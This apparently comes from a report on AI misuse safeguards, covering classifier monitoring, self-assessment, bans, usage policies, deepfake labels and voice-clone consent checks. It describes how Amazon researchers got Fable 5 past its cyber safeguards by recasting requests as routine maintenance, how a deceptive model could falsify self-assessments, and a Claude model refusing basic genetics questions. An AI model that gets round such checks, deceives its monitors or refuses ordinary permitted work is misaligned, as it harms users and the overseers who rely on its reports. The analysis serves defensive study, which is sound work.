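Suppose 10% of participants succeed with only the internet, 15% with the safeguarded model and 30% with the unprotected one. The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points to the success rate and the safeguarded model adds 5, so the safeguards remove 75% of the uplift.

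Suitable pairs of models already exist. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, and R&D World reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Mythos keeps some safeguards, so a developer would have to remove them for the group that uses the model without safeguards. Adding a fourth group with a good open-weight model would show how much an attacker loses by switching to one.

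The trial would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 30%. If the rates were 5% and 10%, which are closer to those in the laboratory trial, it would need about 430 in each group. It is therefore more practical to start with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

Participants would also need to behave like attackers. Researchers could pay them for success, give them published jailbreaks and close their accounts when the real service would. To keep the task harmless but still trigger the safeguards, a developer could treat a benign subject as forbidden during the trial. Anthropic trains its classifiers from written rules, so it could add the subject to those rules and retrain the classifiers. It would also need to train the model itself to refuse the subject.

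## Records from live services: monitoring, bans and identity checks

A developer can still act after a harmful answer has reached the user. Serious misuse usually takes many exchanges, so the developer may be able to cut the user off before they succeed.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic runs several classifiers on its service at once, each for a particular kind of harm. The classifiers are Claude models that Anthropic has fine-tuned for the job or given written instructions. Software ranks the conversations they flag, and staff review the ones that look most serious.

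If a conversation seems to belong to a larger operation, investigators take over. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they work out what the user was doing, identify the person or group if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. Some leads come from intelligence partners or public sources instead of the company's detection tools.

Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, also allows penalties short of a ban. The company may slow down or suspend an account, and block or modify answers.

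A banned user can switch to another company's model, but a report to the police may still have consequences for them. Companies in the United States send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to law enforcement. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested people for making such images with Grok, in some cases after reports from X, the social network that hosts it.

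### A model that rates its own conversations

Checking every conversation with a separate model can be expensive, as it was with the first Constitutional Classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a cheaper method that Anthropic had used since June. After each answer, the service adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

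The method needs little extra computation because the service still holds the model's intermediate calculations for the conversation, so Claude doesn't have to process the text again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the increase at under 2%. The user never sees the assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation.

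Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to example conversations and wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. This stage trained Claude only on the assessments, so that it would not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for getting the format, the category of harm and the other details right, and for giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

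On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier flagged only 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment flagged 78% of those and none of the rest, self-assessment would catch about 62% of all harmful conversations.

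The method seems to work better with models that are more generally capable. In a test of four model sizes described by 凤凰网, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both with 1% false positives. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the model's ability to detect them hardly fell. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak in AISI's tests, but they may be better at recognising misuse afterwards.

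One objection to self-assessment is that the model under attack is also the judge. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026), a software developer points out that a small separate classifier may understand less but is at least isolated from the prompt that fooled the main model. Self-assessment works only if the request to reflect stops the attacker's prompt from controlling the model. A model that had learned to deceive its users could also falsify its assessments.

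The attack results partly support this objection. When Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block answers as they were produced, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Part of the problem was that attackers could see when they were blocked and try something else, which they can't do if the assessment stays hidden. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment for monitoring. Each night, software groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team.

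Anthropic has used the method to find misuse that its other tools missed. In one review, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which it reported to NCMEC.

### Why most flags are false

Harmful conversations are so rare that a detector with a 1% false positive rate will be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. A detector that catches 78% of the harmful ones will flag 780 of them. It will also flag 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, or 99,990. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 100,800 flagged conversations will therefore be harmful.

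At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 3,400 hours. One solution, as in Anthropic's newer filters, is to have a second, more careful classifier examine only what the detector has flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones:

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
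| Flagged by the detector | 780 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| Kept by the second classifier | 702 | 1,000 | 41% |

Staff now have about 57 hours of reading, and two in five of the conversations they open are harmful. The second stage has wrongly screened out 78 harmful conversations, on top of the 220 that the detector missed.

The 1% figure for the second classifier may be optimistic. The harmless conversations that reach it are the ones the detector rated most suspicious, and it may wrongly flag many of them too. If it flagged 10% of them, staff would receive about 10,700 conversations, only 6.6% of them harmful.

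Ranking matters because some cases are much more urgent than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are high-priority, and the detector catches 94 of them. If staff had time to read only 2,000 of the flagged conversations and picked them at random, they would probably find about two of the 94. A good priority score would put most of the 94 near the top of the list.

Grouping flags by account also helps. If an honest user has 50 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 1.4%, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a billion. But false flags are not independent. A penetration tester, who is paid to attack companies' networks with their permission, may have suspicious-looking conversations all day, so grouping alone would put the tester at the top of the list.

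The false positive rate can also change with the news. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, Anthropic's experimental classifier for nuclear misuse wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. The company's artificial test conversations had been more clear-cut than real ones.

Screening in several stages can reduce millions of exchanges to a number that staff can read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for 11 months, until April 2026. When Anthropic later checked the 133 million exchanges, automated review flagged 1,197 as high risk, and further screening left 62 for staff to read. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 1.3 million. However, these figures don't show how many harmful exchanges the automated stages discarded.

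### Whom the companies catch

Developers publish some of their investigations in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-backed groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. One was a Russian espionage group whose planning and attacks targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

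OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar users, including scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs that they were not native speakers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. Each company may therefore have records of only part of what an attacker did.

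Attackers can do a lot before a ban. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took AI access keys, which let a program use a model on a customer's account, from a victim's software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another attack, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A nightly review that groups flags could easily come too late for an attack that fast, though it might prevent the next one.

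In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, called it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the attempts. But a company can only report the attempts it detected, so a 100% disruption rate among published cases would be expected even if it missed most misuse. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". The reports are good evidence that state agencies and organised criminals misuse these models, but weak evidence of how many get caught.

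The same caution applies to the near-absence of newer models from the report. All the cases but one involved Claude models weaker than Fable and Mythos. The exception was a case of distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Stronger safeguards on the newer models may partly explain this, but Fable 5 was public for less than three months of the period, and only vetted organisations could use Mythos.

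### What a count of bans can show

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly 8,000 a day, far too many for investigators to study each one in depth. When Anthropic analysed the techniques of attackers it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, it had enough detail on only 832 accounts.

The number of bans measures how actively a company enforces its rules. Calculating the share of abusive accounts it stops also requires knowing how many it misses. If all 1.45 million bans were correct, they could represent 97% of 1.5 million abusive accounts or under 10% of 15 million. A rise in bans might mean more misuse, better detection or stricter enforcement. One person can have many accounts, and the company's enforcement also covers other violations, such as using Claude from an unsupported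 country. Even a correct ban may come after the user has obtained everything they wanted.

Developers could estimate the number they miss by comparing two detection methods, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose self-assessment finds 780 harmful conversations, another method finds 500, and 400 appear in both sets. The second method has found 400 of the 780, or about 51%. If that is also its success rate overall, the total is

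780 × 500 / 400 = 975.

Together, the two methods have found 880 of the estimated 975 conversations. The estimate assumes that each method misses conversations independently of the other. If both miss conversations disguised in the same way, the true total will be higher, and the attackers who disguise them that way are probably the most skilled. A better test would be to have red teamers misuse ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring staff. The developer would know the exact number of attempts and could measure how many its staff caught and how quickly.

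### Coming back under another name

A ban is more effective when the account is harder to replace, as the earlier calculation of an attacker's chances before a ban showed. Some attackers come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after OpenAI had disrupted it and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

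A service can make it harder for banned users to return by comparing the payment details, devices and patterns of use of new accounts with those of banned ones. Attackers can work around each of these checks, but forgetting one may reveal the connection. They can also use somebody else's account. Harmful requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a real customer, who may have a long and innocent history. Banning the account then punishes that customer, while the attacker needs only another key to continue.

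Resellers create a related problem by opening one account and passing on requests from many buyers, whom the developer never identifies. The account's records combine all the buyers' activity, which makes it hard to recognise one buyer's project spread over several days. Closing the account cuts off every buyer, but they can move to another reseller. The developer can require resellers to identify their customers, but a reseller whose business depends on anonymity has a strong incentive to lie.

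### Identity checks and trusted access

Identity checks make bans last, and they can also show a developer who is behind a dual-use request. In a trusted-access scheme, users prove their identity, and often their employer and purpose, and the developer then relaxes some safeguards for them. Limited release goes further by withholding the model from everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

The case for such schemes is strongest where honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Oathout and colleagues note that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. In biology, the writer at bede.im found that Claude Opus refused to explain basic genetics terms in the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Checking users could reduce such refusals without relaxing the filter for everyone.

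Permission can also be limited to a particular job. According to 凤凰网, an administrator can note in the self-assessment instruction that a user is authorised to look for flaws in a certain open-source program. Claude then stops flagging work on that program but still flags attacks on anything else. This is safer than exempting the user altogether, since a penetration tester's permission to attack one network does not extend to others.

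None of this shows what a person intends. NTI notes that the users in the September threat report's biological cases were researchers whose work might have had harmful applications. Many such researchers would pass an identity check. A criminal can also steal a trusted user's key to get the relaxed safeguards, so trusted accounts need closer monitoring than ordinary ones and, ideally, limits on which devices can use them.

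Identity checks exclude some legitimate users. Students, independent researchers and small open-source projects may have no institution to vouch for them, even though they do useful security work. If a developer accepts weaker proof from them, attackers can offer the same proof.

### The privacy cost

Monitoring requires companies to store and examine conversations that may contain medical questions, legal problems or trade secrets. In the base-rate example, staff would read about 1,000 innocent conversations to find 702 harmful ones, even with the better version of the second stage. Most of these users would never know that staff had read their conversations. ConductAtlas also objects that the policy allows the company to change answers without telling the user.

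Some businesses pay for an arrangement called zero retention, under which the developer does not keep their conversations. This protects the business but makes it much harder to recognise misuse spread over many requests. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a system that looks for misuse across requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). This should help an honest company discover a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It is less obviously useful if the company itself is the attacker, since the attacker then holds the evidence.

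### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Access controls rely on people without permission being unable to easily make their own version. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested this for specialised AI tools in biology. They gave coding agents either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing a tool, along with the original training data and 12 hours on one graphics chip, but no internet access.

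The test covered three tools. One, which the researchers do not name, designs molecules, and its developer has not released the code or weights. The other two are public. ProteinMPNN designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The researchers scored each agent's version as a percentage of the original's score on one main measure, averaged over three attempts:

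| Agent | Closed molecule tool, abstract only | Closed molecule tool, full paper | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% |

All four agents matched the closed tool on this measure, even with only the abstract. For ProteinMPNN, the full paper raised the average score by five to nine percentage points. An attempt cost about $13 for the closed tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. That refusal would not protect the closed tool, because the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen completed the task.

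An agent can score above 100% without having built a better tool. The measure for the closed tool was the share of its designs that were valid molecules, which leaves out much of what makes a design useful. The agents had optimised for that measure. They may also have remembered the public tools' code from training, though this is less likely to explain the result for the closed tool, whose code is not public.

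No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but only by returning known protein structures instead of building a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts scored 58% and 60%, and nearly all of their structures lacked beta sheets, a common feature found in 98 of the original's 100 structures.

AISI expects agents to get better at such work, which would make restricting access a weaker protection for more complex tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues advise developers to be more careful about what they publish, but the result for the closed tool suggests that leaving out technical details may not be enough. The agents had the original training data in every attempt, so withholding the data might protect a tool better than withholding its code, unless someone can assemble a similar collection from public sources.

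## Usage policies, disclaimers and consent boxes

Usage policies are contracts that users accept when they sign up for a service or download a model, and developers can enforce them by banning accounts. They are easy to write and can forbid kinds of misuse that no filter could detect. Disclaimers are also easy to add, as are consent boxes, in which users declare that they have permission for something. All these measures directly affect only people who choose to act on what they read.

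### What the policies prohibit

Klyman (2024) reviewed 30 developers' policies line by line, as they stood in April 2024, for *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Bans on misinformation or disinformation and on harassment were the most common, with 26 policies each. Bans on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children followed, with 21 each. Only seven policies mentioned weapons, and only four mentioned content that encourages eating disorders. All 30 prohibited illegal content, which would include planning a bombing even if the policy didn't mention weapons.

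The number of prohibitions ranged from six for the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates to 69 for Anthropic. Developers of open-weight models listed an average of 24.5, compared with 20 for developers of closed models, but a long list is poor evidence of strong protection. One of Klyman's explanations for the difference is that open developers often can't enforce their rules against individual users, so they lose little by adding another prohibition.

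Klyman also calculated, for each pair of policies, the share of the 127 prohibitions that both included or both left out. This measure makes short policies look alike. The Technology Innovation Institute had six prohibitions and Together, an American company, had seven. Even if they had none in common, their policies would match on 114 of the 127, or 90%. Differences between the longer policies are more informative. Anthropic's policy matched Meta's, Cohere's and Amazon's on less than 60% of the prohibitions, although Amazon's cloud service distributed models from all four companies. To enforce every developer's policy, Amazon would have had to apply several sets of rules or hold every customer to the strictest.

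Some rules protect the developer's business more than the public. Of the 30 policies, 22 prohibited customers from training other models on the outputs or building a competing service. Developers also change their rules to suit new customers. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

### How a written rule can work

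A policy may deter misuse if users know about it and fear the consequences. Klyman expects this to work on companies, which have lawyers and money to lose, but to have little effect on the average individual. Klyman bases this on incentives and did not measure how many users read or obey the policies. Anthropic's 1.45 million bans in half a year show that rule-breaking is common, but they don't measure how many people the rules discouraged. Someone who uses several models also has to keep track of several policies, which Klyman thinks will lead to accidental violations.

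Deterrence also requires visible enforcement. Of 14 developers that supplied information for a 2024 transparency study, ten disclosed something about how they enforced their policies, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave reasons for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

A rule also gives the developer grounds to act on conduct outside its service. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, prohibited customers from automatically posting its models' text where more than 100 people might see it. No filter could enforce this, because each text may be harmless and the violation happens on another website. But if someone reports the posts, the developer can close the account. The developer of an open-weight model has no account to close, so it would have to rely on its licence. A court might not enforce the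 licence, since it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

Policies also protect developers legally. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to cover the company's costs if someone else brings a claim over their use of a model. Klyman objects that such terms can place responsibility on people who cannot bear it. It may be fair to blame a user who deliberately spreads material encouraging self-harm, but much less so to blame a person in crisis who asks a chatbot for help with self-harm.

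A usage policy may be most effective as a specification for other safeguards. OpenAI filtered GPT-4's training data to remove some content that violated its policies, and trained the model to refuse certain prohibited requests. Anthropic used its policy to test whether Claude 3 was refusing harmless requests by mistake. A rule built into a model or filter affects even users who have never read it, but it is only as strong as the training or the filter. Many rules are never built into either. Klyman argues that developers have little incentive to train models against the less common prohibitions, and that the data for building filters is often missing.

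Broad wording can also rule out useful work. Llama 2's policy prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery that could endanger people. This might have stopped a robotics company from using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. Bans on content about illegal drugs can obstruct charities that try to make drug use less dangerous.

### Four kinds of notice

People often use "disclaimer" loosely for several devices that address different readers:

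| Device | Where it appears | Who should act on it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Service warning | On the website or app | Every user, by checking answers before relying on them |
| Warning inside an answer | In the model's own text | The person who asked, by being careful or seeking expert advice |
| Synthetic-media label | On a picture, video or recording | The audience, by discounting what they see or hear |
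| Consent box | On the form for uploading a voice or picture | The user, by stopping if they don't have permission |

A warning works by telling people something they didn't know or had forgotten. It cannot restrain someone who intends harm, because that person already knows that a cloned voice is fake or that its owner never agreed to the cloning. Of these measures, only a label on the output is meant for the potential victim, and an attacker may be able to remove or hide it. For example, a grandmother who hears a cloned voice on the telephone sees neither the label nor the consent box that the caller ticked.

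### Warnings on services and in answers

General warnings that AI makes mistakes seem to have little effect by themselves. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such a warning did not reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. The warning did make a later correction more effective, and together the warning and correction eliminated the article's influence. A service warning may therefore be most useful when more specific information follows it.

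Warnings inside answers have become rarer, at least in medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model stated its own limits, for example by writing that it was not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

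By this measure, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included them in 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average weights all nine models equally, this one accounts for 6.4 of the 7.5 percentage points, so most of the others already rarely included disclaimers.

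Sharma and colleagues want developers to make disclaimers compulsory in medical answers. They found that disclaimers had disappeared, but they did not test how anyone responded to the answers, so their study does not show that patients came to harm as a result. An answer that dropped "I am an AI" but told the user to call an ambulance would count as having no disclaimer, although it might be safer. The researchers also used the models' programming interfaces, so their figures don't include any standing warning in a chatbot's app.

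The points above concern honest users who might trust a wrong answer. A warning does not make correct instructions less useful to someone who intends harm. Some of the jailbroken answers that Franco checked by hand opened with cautious wording, which an attacker can skip. The model can make an answer safer by leaving out the operational detail, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do.

### Labels on synthetic media

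A label on a fake video has a better chance of preventing harm, because it warns the people the video might deceive. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on such labels. But a fake video can still influence people who know it is fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings about deepfake videos in three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake, while others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or no warning. In the second and third experiments, some participants saw a real recording of an actor instead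 of a deepfake. The first two experiments also had a control group, which saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out by background noise.

The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason:

| Video and warning | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake, no warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, general warning | – | 62.5% | – |
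| Fake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | – | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real, wrongly labelled as fake | – | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Incriminating words inaudible | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

In the second experiment, the fake video raised the share from 10.4% to 86.5%, and the specific warning lowered it to 47.1%, removing about half of the video's effect. Disbelief in the warning does not explain the rest. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who had read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of them still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

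These results may exaggerate the problem. Both the official and the bribe were fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of a story and accepted the bribe as true only within it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small, and the figure of 47.1% comes from only 34 people.

Spearing and colleagues found similar results in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. In both experiments, a specific warning lowered participants' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Even combined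 with the warning, this information only halved the video's effect, compared with an unlabelled video of a supposedly respectable witness.

One explanation is that people prefer a doubtful account to none. The participants knew that someone had caused the accident, and accepting the warning would have left them with no suspect. A label might therefore work better alongside a true account of what happened, but corrections also have limits. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which fabricated clips reduced support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

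Labels can also reduce trust in genuine recordings. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly labelled the real confession as fake in their second experiment, the share of participants who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A guilty politician could exploit this by dismissing a real recording as a deepfake. General warnings carry a similar risk. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment, participants learned that at least one of the videos they were about to see was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the single fake, and nearly half wrongly selected more than one video.

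Labels are likely to be less effective outside the laboratory. In the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, the warning appeared alone on screen for at least five seconds, whereas a label on social media may be small and easy to miss. The researchers also knew which video was fake, but a platform has to find that out first, and the person who made the video has good reason to hide it.

### Boxes that ask for a promise

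Voice-cloning services need only a short recording to produce speech in someone's voice. Film-makers use them for dubbing, and criminals use them to pose as relatives in trouble. The obvious safeguard is to require the speaker's permission, and many services have enforced this by asking users to tick a box confirming that they have it.

In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of consent checks at six voice-cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman (2025) reported the results to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The researchers easily cloned the voice with four of the services: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user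 had the legal right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required the speaker to say a particular phrase first.

The spoken phrase is a stronger safeguard than a tick box because it requires the speaker's cooperation, which an attacker may not have, while anyone willing to lie can tick a box. But a consent check doesn't identify the customer. Descript required the phrase but, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both. If a criminal had got past its consent check, investigators would have had little to trace.

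Brookman recommends that services combine several measures. They could have the speaker read a unique script, collect credit card details, block the voices of famous people and refuse to generate phrases common in scams. They could also watermark the audio with a hidden signal that identifies it as artificial, and offer a tool that recognises their own output. A watermark helps only if somebody checks for it, so it is more useful to an investigator than to the person answering the phone. According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs replied that it already had other safeguards, including customer screening and technology that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. That technology would not have blocked the test, which used an ordinary employee's voice.

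More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify for relying on little more than a checkbox. Testers for its *Draft Complaint* (2026) cloned the voices of a private person and of Joe Biden, and had artificial voices read out messages from known scams. The service blocked none of them. Speechify also asked users to read a script aloud, but the complaint calls this check easy to evade. It argues that presenting an ineffective safeguard as real protection is itself deceptive, since the public may believe the company has checked for consent. These are allegations by a campaigning organisation, although they fit the earlier result from Consumer Reports.

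It is harder to tell how much fraud better checks would prevent. The complaint cites $3.5 billion in reported losses to impersonation scams in the United States in 2025, but that figure includes scams that involved no AI. The companies have more relevant records. In letters for the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had caught only after producing the clone. She also asked how the company keeps banned users from returning. Answers would give a rough idea of whether the rule has any effect, though they would leave out undetected attempts.

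### Honest mistakes and honest researchers

Most users don't intend harm, and rules and warnings can help them avoid causing it by accident. A disclaimer may prompt a patient to check a chatbot's advice with a pharmacist. A consent box may stop someone from cloning a colleague's voice for a joke without permission. The Consumer Reports test didn't include honest users who might have changed their minds, so its results don't count against this benefit. A ticked box also makes it difficult for users to plead ignorance later. A label that halves a fake video's influence is worth having, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for taking the video down.

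Usage policies can also discourage safety research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' policies, even if the tester only wants to report the weakness. Many companies promise not to take legal action against well-meaning security researchers, but these promises may not cover jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their ordinary security programmes. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such research. Some developers of open models leave out usage restrictions altogether, partly to avoid deterring researchers.

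A ban also does more harm to a researcher than to a criminal. The researcher works under a real name and may need the account for other projects, while the criminal can buy another account. Strict enforcement could therefore reduce the number of people who report jailbreaks more than the number who use them. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly researchers' complaints, with no estimate of how much testing they have abandoned.

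Developers reasonably object to a blanket exemption because any attacker could claim to be a researcher. They can instead approve testers in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, though the confidentiality agreements put some people off. An exemption could also depend on what testers do with their results. Someone who reports a jailbreak privately and gives the developer time to fix it has behaved differently from an attacker, even if both typed the same prompts.

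## Incidents in which safeguards were tested

Incidents show how safeguards perform outside tests, but they are a badly biased sample. Blocked attacks and undetected successful ones seldom become public, so counting known cases cannot establish how often safeguards fail.

How a case comes to light also limits what anyone can learn from it. Outsiders could count the sexualised images that Grok made in the winter of 2025 to 2026 because the chatbot posted them on a public account, but they could not count the images people made in its private app. A developer investigating an attack has little evidence beyond its own model's records. No case has a control group, so nobody can tell whether an attacker who used a chatbot would have managed just as well with older tools, or would have switched to another model after a refusal.

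### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers with an unusually wide safety margin, and arranged to keep customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse afterwards. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, AISI and private firms tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

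Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a narrower way past the safeguards. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, gives the fullest outside description. Anthropic had shown her the research paper. The Amazon team collected open-source programs with publicly known flaws, wrote some new code with deliberate flaws, and asked three Claude models to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The team then presented the work as routine maintenance and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

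Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday's events differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw it and told only of a "national security threat". The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive met officials, including the Treasury secretary, and that President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards.

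A letter imposing export controls reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including U.S. residents and Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., three days after the launch.

### Three views of the same finding

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the threat. Most of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed officials. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the level of Mythos. A source familiar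 with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said nothing would have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. When it later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws Fable 5 had found, and every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

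The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers no uplift. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could do, because the test programs contained flaws that ordinary models could find. The tests therefore could not show whether the same approach would also get Fable 5 to find harder flaws. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. The best way to check this would be to test the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find.

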